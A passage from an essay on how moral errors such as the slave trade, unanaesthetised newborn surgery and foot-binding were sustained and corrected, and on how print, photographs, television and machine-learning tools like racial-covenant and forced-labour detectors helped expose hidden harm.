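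A year later the Commons voted for gradual abolition. MPs had learned little about the trade in the meantime, but roughly 390,000 people had signed petitions against it. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, a printed report of the session, records that Dundas himself presented the petition from Edinburgh. The evidence had apparently persuaded the public, who then put pressure on MPs. That pressure had much less effect on the unelected House of Lords, which decided to hear the witnesses again and let the matter drop. Opponents of abolition had now gained time twice by asking for more evidence.

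In 1793 the Commons refused to revive the plan and defeated a bill to stop British traders supplying foreign colonies. Parliament passed a similar ban in 1806, after abolitionists presented it as a way to hurt France and its allies in wartime. Anthis and Anthis suggest that campaigners whose moral arguments are not working should look for indirect measures like this one. The 1806 act is better evidence for interest than for ignorance, since the change was in what Parliament stood to gain.

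### The West India interest

Contemporaries called the planters and merchants who defended colonial slavery the West India interest. Dumas's doctoral thesis (2012) describes how they formed committees to produce propaganda, disputed abolitionists' accounts of colonial life, and mocked their rhetoric as sentimental. They still had much to defend after 1807. History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) notes that the enslaved population of Jamaica alone was larger than the population of any British city except London.

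Taylor (2014), in *Conservative Political Economy and the Problem of Colonial Slavery, 1823–1833*, argues that the lobby also produced economic ideas. Conservatives of the time wanted to bind the empire together with preferential tariffs and a strong merchant fleet, and Taylor thinks these ideals developed mainly as the lobby's answer to abolitionists. A reader could sincerely accept the theory without knowing its origin. Interest and ignorance are therefore hard to separate, because people with an interest in a practice can spread false or one-sided beliefs about it among people who have no such interest.

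The campaign against slavery itself began in 1823, when the MP Thomas Buxton proposed gradual emancipation. George Canning, the foreign secretary, responded with measures to improve the treatment of enslaved people. Reaction's *Between the Lines*, a review of Taylor's book *The Interest*, judges that these measures let the slaveholders hide their inaction. Taylor names Canning, the home secretary and the Duke of Wellington among the slaveholders' friends in government, and says that influential journals printed defences of slavery based on the Bible, race and imperial security.

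That August, enslaved people in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, rebelled under Quamina Gladstone and his son Jack. They believed that Parliament had voted to free them and that their masters were hiding the news, as Australian Book Review recounts. In fact, Buxton had only made a speech. The colonists crushed the revolt with gunfire, torture and executions.

In December 1831, Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, led a much larger revolt in Jamaica. The authorities executed more than 300 people, and white mobs wrecked the missionaries' chapels. Some missionaries then sailed to Britain and told public meetings and parliamentary committees what they had seen. So even the revolt worked partly by informing people, though the missionaries would not have had such a hearing without it.

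The Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote and abolished dozens of tiny constituencies where rich men, including West Indian proprietors, had been able to buy seats. Cabot (2024), also reviewing Taylor's book, treats the Jamaican revolt and the Reform Act together as the crucial blow to the defenders of slavery. Reaction's reviewer cites religious feeling and the declining profits of Caribbean sugar as well.

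The government still had to pay the owners. It first offered them a loan of £15 million, but they bargained it up to a gift of £20 million, about 40 per cent of the state's annual spending. This came to about £25 for each of the 800,000 people the act covered, who received nothing. Kumarasingham, in *The Price of Freedom*, puts the top price for one person at £5,800 in today's money. He adds that many of the new "apprentices" worked unpaid in worse conditions than before, with flogging and chains.

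This sequence closely fits both the interest hypothesis and Anderson's view that argument alone seldom moves the powerful. Owners resisted for decades and gave way after revolts and electoral reform had weakened them, and then only for a large payment. But the planters' interest does not explain why anyone else wanted to buy them out. British taxpayers, most of whom had never owned a slave, took on an enormous bill to free people they would never meet, and many must have done so because they had come to believe that slavery was wrong.

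### What American slaveholders feared

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted large numbers of pamphlets to ministers, officials and other prominent white southerners. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, took the pamphlets from the post office and burned them. The postmaster general let southern postmasters hold back such mail, and President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban it. Congress refused, and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to detain mail unlawfully, but many in the South continued to hold back abolitionist mail.

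Also in 1836, the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without printing or discussing it. The House kept some version of this "gag rule" until 1844, although former president John Quincy Adams fought it for years.

If evidence and argument made no difference, slaveholders had little reason to go to this trouble. Information threatened slavery mainly by reaching people who did not profit from it. Slaveholders already knew how they treated the people they owned. But enslaved people who heard of the pamphlets might rebel, as Nat Turner and his followers had done in Virginia in 1831, and white southerners who owned no slaves might start to wonder why they were defending those who did.

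Suppression also worked against slaveholders, because it gave northerners who cared little about slavery a grievance of their own when they lost their right to petition. According to *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, fear of the "Slave Power", the political influence of rich slaveholders, had far more appeal in the North than arguments about the suffering of enslaved people. Many northerners feared that planters would buy up the best land in the West.

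### Did Britain give up anything valuable?

Historians have argued for eighty years about whether Britain abolished slavery because it was no longer profitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the West Indian colonies declined after the American Revolution. Manufacturers then wanted cheap sugar and free trade more than they wanted protection for planters. On this account, the abolitionists succeeded because British capitalism no longer depended on slavery.

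Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. He used trade figures to show that the West Indies were at least as important to British commerce in the years before 1807 as they had been before the American Revolution. The slave trade was thriving and planters were opening new land. Drescher concluded that abolition caused the islands' decline by cutting off the supply of labour. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

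Anthis and Anthis note that historians still disagree about the economic value of the trade, but Drescher's argument is more convincing for 1807. Eric Williams's explanation is stronger for 1833, when Caribbean sugar was struggling, although the owners' fight for compensation shows that slavery was still worth a lot to them. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Brown accepts a comparison with fossil fuels. Slavery, like oil today, was built into the way people lived, so abandoning it took unusual imagination and commitment, and he doesn't think economic forces would naturally have ended it.

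If Drescher is right, moral belief did more than reflect economic interest, but it doesn't follow that ignorance was the main obstacle. Parliament had plenty of evidence about the British slave trade by 1791, and the trade lasted another sixteen years.

### Surgery on newborns

False belief played a much larger part in a case from twentieth-century medicine. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. One common operation closes a blood vessel near the heart that should have closed after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding that in 77 per cent of these operations, the babies received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A baby given a muscle relaxant cannot cry or pull away, so the usual method also hid the best evidence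 against it.

Doctors gave several reasons for thinking that newborns felt little or no pain. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, mention early studies that treated babies' reactions as mere reflexes, and the argument that babies would not remember the pain. Another argument was that their nerves lacked enough myelin, a coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey answered that pain signals in adults also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. The signals move more slowly in a baby, but they have a shorter distance to travel.

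Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* calls the belief centuries old. But Kahler (2001), in *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals*, cites the anaesthetist Benjamin Lee as saying that until the late nineteenth century people thought children felt pain *more* intensely than adults. If Lee is right, the older view was closer to the truth and modern science introduced the error.

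Many doctors also withheld strong painkillers because they feared the drugs might stop a frail baby's heart or breathing. Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987), a study of 16 premature babies having the operation near the heart. All of them received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The eight without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones, broke down more protein over the next few days, and had more problems with circulation and metabolism. Yuki and colleagues add that the babies given fentanyl needed less help from a ventilator afterwards.

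A second trial, of 36 newborns, compared nitrous oxide with and without the anaesthetic halothane, and again the babies with less anaesthesia had more complications. In 1992 Anand and Hickey published a third trial, of 45 newborns having heart surgery. None of the 30 who received deep anaesthesia and continuous pain relief afterwards died, while 4 of the 15 who received lighter treatment did. The trials were small, but in all three the babies who received less anaesthesia or pain relief did worse, and the first two had already addressed the fear about safety.

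Practice changed quickly. In *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988), 60 of the 66 members of a British and Irish association of specialists answered a questionnaire. Most already thought newborns felt pain but were reluctant to prescribe pain relief. Catholic Medical Quarterly's *Does the Fetus Feel Pain* (1996) reports that 13 per cent of these respondents thought babies in their first week felt no pain and 23 per cent were undecided. When researchers repeated the survey in the mid-1990s, every anaesthetist who answered accepted that newborns feel pain, and nine in ten always or usually gave them opioids during major surgery. In the United States, *Neonatal pain* (1993) found much the same among 352 specialists in newborn care.

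The first of these surveys shows that the belief about safety mattered more than the belief about pain, since most of the anaesthetists already thought that babies suffer. The trials showed that anaesthesia also helped babies recover, which gave doctors a reason to use it even if they were still unsure what babies feel.

Pressure from parents also contributed to the change. Jill Lawson discovered from medical records that her premature son Jeffrey had been awake and paralysed during heart surgery, although a doctor had assured her that he would have an anaesthetic. He died soon afterwards. When the *Washington Post* published her story, other parents came forward with theirs. Lee thought this pressure brought change sooner than research alone would have, and Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, considers the Lawson story as important as the findings. But the people the parents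 opposed had no financial interest in operating on conscious babies, and no lobby demanded £20 million in compensation for stopping.

The change was less complete for minor procedures. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* reports that babies in intensive care undergo an average of about ten painful procedures a day and receive specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time. The old fear had some basis here, because the researchers stopped that trial early when morphine impaired the babies' breathing and did not seem to relieve their pain. Correcting a false belief also doesn't help much if people lack the training and supplies to act on the true one. Okonkwo, Okolo and Omoigberale (2023), in *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, surveyed 256 doctors and nurses in Nigeria. At least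 95 per cent knew that newborns feel pain, but only about two-thirds of the doctors knew about ways to manage it, and the hospitals lacked some of the usual drugs.

### Foot-binding

Tam notes that Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet although they knew it was cruel. No class lived off the practice as planters lived off slavery. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in a 1996 article that foot-binding was a convention, which each family followed because the others did. Families with sons wanted brides with bound feet, so a family that stopped binding on its own might be unable to find its daughter a husband.

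Suppose a family counts the pain of binding its daughter's feet as a loss of 1 and her failure to marry well as a loss of 3. If every groom's family insists on bound feet, the family loses less by binding, so it binds. If only a quarter of them insist, the expected loss from refusing falls to 0.75, and the family stops. All the families in a town might therefore go on binding even if every one of them would prefer that nobody did.

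Reformers found a way to end footbinding, which had lasted for centuries. From 1874 they founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for daughters whose feet were left unbound. Mackie cites figures from Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, where 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and almost none in 1919.

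Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a rival explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly women. They argue that foot-binding kept girls sitting at home, where they spun and wove for their families, and that it died out when factory-made cloth made this work worthless. If they are right, foot-binding lasted partly through interest, because parents benefited from it. Its rapid collapse fits Mackie's theory, but factory cloth was spreading in the same decades, so the speed alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. The two explanations may also hold for different regions.

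### What AI could have altered

AI would probably have helped newborns the most. By the early 1980s, Robinson and Gregory had shown that premature babies could safely have opioid anaesthesia, and physiologists knew that adult pain signals don't depend on thick myelin. A system that read across medical specialties could have pointed out that the usual arguments against it were weak and suggested a trial. Someone would still have had to run the trial, because hospital records would have been a poor substitute. Doctors tended to give the frailest babies the least anaesthesia, and deaths among those babies would have made anaesthesia look safer than it was. But the trial that mattered most needed only 16 patients, and doctors could have run it years earlier.

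AI could have saved the abolitionists much work and perhaps shortened the inquiries of 1788 to 1791 from years to weeks. The Lords could then have found another excuse for delay, and the West India committees could have used the same tools to produce more propaganda. Better information might even have slowed the end of slavery in one respect. If the enslaved people of Demerara had learned that Parliament had passed nothing, they might not have risen when they did. That could have saved many lives in 1823, but uprisings helped make slavery harder to defend.

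AI would have been useful against foot-binding as a way to collect conditional promises. It could have asked every family in a county, in confidence, whether they would stop if enough others did, and announced the result only once enough had agreed. The reform societies did something similar, one member at a time. Families would still have had to trust the count, and trust their neighbours to keep their word when the neighbours' sons came to marry. And if Bossen and Gates are right, mothers who needed the yarn their daughters spun would have answered no.

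## Information technologies in earlier moral reform

Campaigners against earlier moral errors also used new information technologies, or found new uses for old ones. British abolitionists used cheap print, critics of King Leopold's rule in the Congo used photographs, and the American civil rights movement used television. Each technology helped with some of the steps from harm to correction, but only where people had organised to use it.

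### Print and the campaign against the slave trade

England had had printing presses for three centuries when the London committee formed in 1787, so print alone can't explain why the campaign began then. Anthis and Anthis report that the American Quaker Anthony Benezet published a pamphlet against slavery in 1766, and that by 1768 supporters had given copies to every available MP. No national campaign followed. They also list better roads, an excellent postal service, lively newspapers and little censorship among the things Britain had by the late eighteenth century. From 1771 newspapers could also report speeches in Parliament. The committee of 1787 used all of these in one coordinated campaign.

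The abolitionist movement's most famous picture, a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, was based on a table of measurements. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of captives a ship could carry for its size, and had a naval captain measure several Liverpool slave ships, including the *Brookes*. The abolitionists wanted to convince the public that even a regulated trade was inhumane. *Visualizing the Middle Passage* describes how an artist in Plymouth drew rows of captives inside an outline of the ship, and how the London committee redrew the plan from the captain's exact figures, giving each person just enough room to lie flat. The new plan held 470 people, close to the 454 that the law allowed. The ship had carried between 609 and 740 on its four previous voyages.

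The diagram therefore understated what had happened on the *Brookes*, as the text beneath it stated. This made it very hard to dismiss, as did its use of Parliament's own measurements. Thomas Clarkson recalled that many people who saw the picture thought the regulation itself "perfect barbarism". Age of Revolution's *Description of a Slave Ship* puts the print run at over 7,000 posters, and according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan and Sections of a Slave Ship*, MPs received copies in April 1789. Two years later, most MPs who voted still opposed abolition.

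Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom in 1766, gave a first-hand account of a slave ship's hold in his 1789 autobiography, *The Interesting Narrative*. The book went through nine editions in five years while he toured Britain and Ireland selling it. London Museum's *The Liverpool slave ship Brookes* quotes his memory of "the shrieks of the women and the groans of the dying". Hostile newspapers claimed in 1792 that he had been born in the Caribbean and had never made the crossing, and he responded in later editions by naming people who had known him when he first arrived in England. The literary scholar Vincent Carretta later found a baptismal record and a naval list that give his birthplace as Carolina, and historians still disagree about where he was born. Opponents could challenge Equiano's testimony by attacking his credibility, but they could do little to dispute the measurements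 of a ship's deck.

### The sugar boycott

In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet urging Britons to give up West Indian sugar and rum. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. His estimate was rough, but it showed readers that they were personally involved and could act by changing what they bought. Women, who could not vote, led much of the boycott. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) mentions an abolitionist pamphlet that sold around 70,000 copies in four months.

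Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar. Nobody can say how much this hurt the planters, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue began the same year. The revolt cut the supply and raised the price, so many families would have bought less sugar anyway.

The boycott also depended on a sense of national guilt. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that Britons signed petitions and gave up slave-grown produce largely because they felt their own nation was complicit. After Britain freed the slaves in its own colonies, they showed much less concern about foreign slaves who produced the goods they bought. They were no less informed about slavery than before, but they no longer felt responsible for it.

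### Counting petitions

Petitions turned public attention into pressure on MPs. In December 1787 a meeting in Manchester petitioned against the slave trade, and the town's committee spent nearly £130 printing its resolutions in newspapers across the country, with an appeal for other towns to do the same. Within weeks most large towns were preparing petitions. *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020) credits the campaigners with perfecting a method that many later movements copied, in which a central committee worked with local branches by post and print and timed the petitions to support its allies in Parliament.

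| Year | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 100 to 183 | tens of thousands |
| 1792 | 519 | about 400,000 |
| 1833 | about 4,750 | nearly 1.25 million |

The higher figure for 1788 comes from New Internationalist, and the lower one counts only the first months of the year. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* gives the total number of petitions for 1792 and says 185 of them came from Scotland, largely because William Dickson had spent three months touring it. *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) gives the number of signatures for that year. Britain then had about 10 million people, so roughly one in 25 signed, if nobody signed twice. Parliament's clerks seldom counted signatures before 1833, and nobody can count them now because routine clear-outs and the fire of 1834 destroyed nearly all the original petitions.

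An article in the *Monthly Repository* of July 1833, reproduced by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, found that slavery had drawn more petitions than any other subject, but with an average of only 263 names on each. Petitions against the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive, averaged 1,130. The writer, who opposed slavery, thought that a high average showed strong public feeling and that many small petitions showed good organisation, and suspected "petition-manufacturing machinery". One antislavery petition had the names of 179,000 women, according to The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England*. Without it the average drops to about 225, close to the 212 names on a typical petition from a Dissenting (non-Anglican Protestant) congregation. Chapels evidently organised much of the petitioning. The signatures may still have been sincere, but the total measures organisation as well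 as opinion.

In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey shows who organized the petitions in Plymouth. Local men usually began by signing a formal request for the mayor to call a public meeting. Lawyers made up nearly a quarter of the signatories to the largest request, in 1826, and many of the same people ran the town's Law Society, Medical Society and library. Without such a network, a town could have read the pamphlets and still not sent a petition to London.

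Print also helped the planters. Mullen reports that defenders of the slave trade spent over £2,000 in 1792–93, twice the abolitionists' budget. Mullen also reports that about sixty MPs had West Indian connections, while about thirty were committed abolitionists. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that both sides petitioned both Houses. History Workshop's *Petition, Petition, Petition* calls petitions "a politically neutral technology", and some of the largest later petitions defended the established churches.

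Print sped up the spread of objections to the British slave trade far more than it sped up abolition. The campaign began with a small London committee and produced more than a hundred petitions in less than a year, but Parliament took another nineteen years to ban the trade.

### Photographs from the Congo

In 1890 the black American historian George Washington Williams visited the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private possession, and published an open letter accusing him of forced labour and killings. Williams died the next year, and conditions grew worse as demand for rubber rose. Soldiers and company guards took hostages and killed villagers who did not bring in enough rubber. Some cut off hands to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges. Missionaries reported this for years, and Leopold's officials denied it.

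In May 1904 a man named Nsala came to the mission at Baringa with the severed hand and foot of his small daughter, whom company guards had killed. Alice Seeley Harris, an English missionary, photographed him looking at them. She and her husband John later showed this picture and others with a slide projector at hundreds of public meetings. In Mark Twain's satire *King Leopold's Soliloquy* (1905), the king complains of "the incorruptible kodak", which he calls the only witness he could not bribe.

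Photographs mainly helped reformers record the harm and get people to listen to their argument. Belgium took the Congo from Leopold in 1908, eighteen years after Williams's letter but only four after Harris's photograph. The camera explains at most part of that difference, because the British consul Roger Casement's official report on the atrocities also appeared in 1904, and the journalist E. D. Morel's campaign, the Congo Reform Association, began that year. Morel had first become suspicious without photographs, while working for a shipping line, when he saw that its ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and took back mostly guns and ammunition.

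The campaign also had an easier opponent than the abolitionists. Leopold was a foreign king, and British audiences gave up almost nothing by condemning him. British campaigners paid much less attention to the neighbouring French Congo, which had a similar rubber system. Even in Leopold's Congo, the pictures showed only part of the harm, since a missing hand was easier to photograph than the hunger and disease that probably killed far more people. As in Britain in 1833, the owner received compensation. Belgium took over the colony's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Forced labour continued under the new government, though with fewer atrocities.

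### Television and civil rights

Fewer than one American home in ten had a television in 1950, and nearly nine in ten had one by 1960. Civil rights leaders understood that television could show their protests to the whole country, but they learned that its effect depended on how their opponents behaved. In Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and 1962, police chief Laurie Pritchett had his men arrest hundreds of protesters without beating them in public. The cameras had little to film, and the campaign won almost nothing. In Birmingham, Alabama, in May 1963, the police used dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, and viewers across the country saw it. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill the following month.

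On 7 March 1965, state troopers attacked about 600 people marching for the vote in Selma, Alabama. That evening ABC interrupted a film about the Nuremberg trials to show the attack to around 48 million viewers. President Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law eight days later and signed it in August. Black southerners had been demanding the vote for generations, so television shortened only the last part of the delay.

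*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) measures the effect of civil rights protests from 1960 to 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or mobs attacked, led to more news coverage of civil rights and more speeches about it in Congress. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. When protesters began the violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder. Wasow relied mainly on newspapers, so his results do not isolate the effect of television. They fit Anderson's view that contention moves people, with the media carrying news of it to those who were not there.

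Vested interests also controlled some of the stations. WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, blamed technical trouble when it cut away from network programmes that featured civil rights leaders. Black residents and a church group challenged its licence, and a federal court finally took it away in 1969, four years after the Voting Rights Act.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Almost every American home had a television by 1963, so researchers can't compare places that saw Birmingham with places that did not. They can learn more when a technology reaches different places at different times. Suppose that half the women in a village think a husband may beat his wife, and that the share falls to 40 per cent after cable television arrives. Cable may have caused the fall, or attitudes may have been changing everywhere. If the share in similar villages without cable fell from 50 to 46 per cent over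 the same period, the estimated effect of cable is

(40 − 50) − (46 − 50) = −6 percentage points.

This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without cable. Researchers can check this assumption because cable arrived in different villages at different times. If villages that will get cable next year are already changing faster than the rest, something other than cable is causing the difference. If each village changes only after its own cable arrives, any other cause would have to coincide with cable's arrival in a different year for each group of villages.

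In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of the villages got cable during that time. The most popular programmes were soap operas about city families, in which women were often educated and worked outside the home. After cable arrived, the share of women who wanted their next child to be a boy fell by 12 percentage points, and women named about 10 per cent fewer situations in which they thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Women also reported more say in household decisions, an increase about as large as one would expect from five more years of schooling.

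These are very large effects for two years of television. The women may merely have learned which answers sounded modern. Jensen and Oster reply that births also fell and more young children seemed to be going to school, which is harder to explain this way. They did not measure whether husbands beat their wives less. Economists also understood only later that the standard calculation partly compares villages new to cable with villages that have had it for years, which can mislead if cable is still changing attitudes in the older cable villages.

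Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied a slower change in *Soap Operas and Fertility*. The Brazilian network Globo spread across the country between 1965 and 1991, and its evening soap operas showed very small families. Of the main female characters under 50, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. When Globo reached an area, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 per cent. The fall began only after the signal arrived. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no such effect. Parents within Globo's range were also far more likely to name babies after characters in that year's soap operas, which is evidence that they were watching.

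Having many children is not a moral error, so the Brazilian study is evidence about how norms change but not about whether they improve. The programmes in both countries offered little evidence or argument. They showed people living differently, and many viewers began to want something similar. Watching them was a little like observing an experiment in living, but scriptwriters had chosen the outcomes.

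### The same media spreading moral error

Like soap operas, racist films can change norms without giving reasons. *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrayed the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who saved the South from brutal black men. It toured the United States for five years, and Desmond Ang's *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate* (2023) used its arrival in different counties at different times to study its effects. Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in a county in the month after the film arrived. Because the producers might have chosen places where racism was already growing, Ang studied the long-term effects using the locations of suitable theatres that existed before the film came out. Counties that showed it had more support for the Klan in the 1920s and still have more hate crimes and hate groups a century later.

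During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, which allowed David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, to compare how many people in each were later prosecuted for taking part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect came through neighbouring villages, where militias recruited more men. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers and found that most described pressure from other men, while few described being moved by the radio. The two findings are compatible, since Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate leaves nine tenths of the violence to other causes.

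Radio's political effect in Germany in this period depended more on who controlled the broadcasts and who was listening than on the technology itself. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* that while democratic governments controlled the news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with good reception. Once Hitler was chancellor and controlled the broadcasts, radio helped the Nazis instead. Their antisemitic propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already strong, and it backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

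### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI systems make evidence easier to obtain, as print and photography did. Clarkson travelled some 35,000 miles for his campaign, and an AI system could search more records in a day than he saw in his life. AI also reaches a very wide audience, and it can help the side with more money, as print helped the West India committees. However persuasive AI proves to be, this history gives no reason to expect that it will persuade people only of what is true.

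Photographs helped reformers partly because they were hard to fake. When Casement reported that a guard had cut off a boy's hand, Congo officials replied that a wild boar had bitten it off, but they could hardly deny that the hand was missing. AI can produce a convincing picture of an atrocity that never happened, which gives the guilty an excuse to dismiss real pictures as fakes. Campaigners may rely less on single images and more on evidence their opponents have already accepted, as abolitionists did with Parliament's measurements of the slave ship *Brookes*.

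The greatest difference is that editors and photographers chose which human testimony readers saw, but readers still had to decide whether what it showed was wrong. An AI system can collect the testimony, summarise it and deliver a verdict in the same answer. Abolitionists used the deck measurements of a slave ship to draw the captives lying on it. An AI system asked about the slave trade in 1789 could have used the same measurements to report, correctly, that the new law was giving the typical captive about seven square feet of deck instead of six. If it reflected the common opinion of the day, it might have added that the problem was on its way to being solved.

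## Using AI to gather evidence of hidden harm

In the care-home example, the evidence of harm was in night logs that nobody had read as a set. Researchers have similarly used machine learning to search real records, including property deeds, ship tracks and X-rays. They found a good deal that people had missed, but in each case someone had first decided what to look for.

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

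In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying the property. The Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948 and Congress made them illegal in 1968, but they stayed in the records. In 2021 California ordered its 58 counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records. In a trial, two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. Reading nonstop at a minute a page, one person would need 160 years to finish all the records.

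*AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for racial covenants in 7.2 million pages of deeds from before 1980. Software first turned the scans into text, with many errors, such as "Causasan" for "Caucasian", and could not read the handwritten deeds from before 1902. The team labelled 3,801 pages by hand, some of them from other states. They used four-fifths of these to train Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, to spot covenants and copy out their wording, and kept the rest for testing. The trained model found 99.4 per cent of the covenants in the test pages and wrongly flagged no clean pages. A keyword search found 97 per cent of the covenants but wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the clean pages.

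On the full collection, the model made a mistake that had not appeared in the test. Some deeds from the 1970s *forbade* racial discrimination, and the model, which had seen no such clauses in training, mistook them for covenants. The team discarded every alert with a model confidence below 75 per cent, which removed more than nine in ten of the later false alarms and no known covenants. They then checked a random sample of 200 remaining alerts and found two mistakes.

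The search found about 8,600 deeds with racial covenants. Running the model took a week and cost $356, while paying people to read the same pages would have cost about $1.9 million. Because one deed could cover a whole neighbourhood, Surani and colleagues estimate that covenants applied to one in three properties in the county in 1950. Ten developers were responsible for roughly a third of the deeds. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold at least 50 burial plots for white people only.

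County staff check the model's findings, and a county lawyer must approve each redaction. Lawyers had confirmed more than 5,200 of the covenants when the study appeared. Before 2021, California relied on homeowners to request redactions, and San José Spotlight's *Los Gatos resident aims to erase racist language* reports that fewer than a dozen of the county's redactions came from those requests. The team has since worked with other counties, including Yolo, whose clerk-recorder presented the results of its programme in March 2026, according to West Sacramento News-Ledger's *Yolo County Marks Milestone in Eliminating Unlawful Restrictive Covenants* (2026).

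The redactions gave nobody new rights because the covenants had lost their legal force decades earlier. Some critics would rather spend the money on housing. The law professor Carol Rose compared mass redaction to Stalin deleting a rival from the record, although California's law requires counties to keep the original deeds. The findings are probably more useful as history. Gordon Yamate, whose Japanese American parents felt unwelcome in Los Gatos in the 1960s, has used them to ask the town council to publicly acknowledge its covenants.

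### Why accurate detectors raise so many false alarms

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of abusive sites and 95 per cent of innocent ones, and that 1 site in 100 is abusive. Out of 10,000 sites, it flags 95 of the 100 abusive ones. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 innocent ones, which makes 495 false alarms. The share of its alerts that are correct is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent.

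Anyone who treated the alerts as proof would accuse five innocent owners for every guilty one. Even if the detector were 99 per cent accurate for both guilty and innocent owners, half its alerts would be wrong.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose an inspector who is also right 95 per cent of the time visits the 590 flagged sites. If her mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 78 per cent of the sites she judges abusive will be abusive. She also makes 590 visits instead of 10,000, though the two checks together miss about ten abusive sites.

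The Santa Clara test could have badly misled the county about false alarms. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand deeds in the real collection, and only about 200 test pages had none. A model that raises no false alarms on 200 pages could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms in 7.2 million pages. The later check of 200 alerts ruled this out, as it implied that the model wrongly flagged only about one in 80,000 pages without a covenant.

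### Forced labour at sea and in brick kilns

Fishing crews can spend months at sea on vessels that labour inspectors never board. McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, looked for forced labour in the tracking signals that large vessels broadcast. Longliners and trawlers with reported forced labour sailed farther from port, fished more hours a day and made fewer but longer voyages than others. A model trained on about twenty known cases of forced labour classified 14 to 26 per cent of some 16,000 vessels as high-risk. Between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on them.

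Researchers usually train a detector on both positive and negative examples, but nobody had a reliable list of vessels that did not use forced labor. McDonald and colleagues therefore compared the known cases with vessels of unknown status, some of which presumably used forced labor too. Joo, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries*, improved the method and trained it on 72 cases, each covering one vessel for one year. Their model identified 89 per cent of the known cases when they were held out of training. It also cleared 98 per cent of 53 trawlers that government inspectors had certified as having decent conditions. It flagged 28 per cent of all yearly vessel records, which Joo and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

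The 89 per cent is an average over very different fleets. The model identified all 14 known cases among squid jiggers, which fish at night, but it flagged 93 per cent of all squid jiggers. Flagging 93 per cent of them at random would identify all 14 cases more than a third of the time. Among trawlers, the model flagged only 6 per cent and identified 5 of the 11 known cases.

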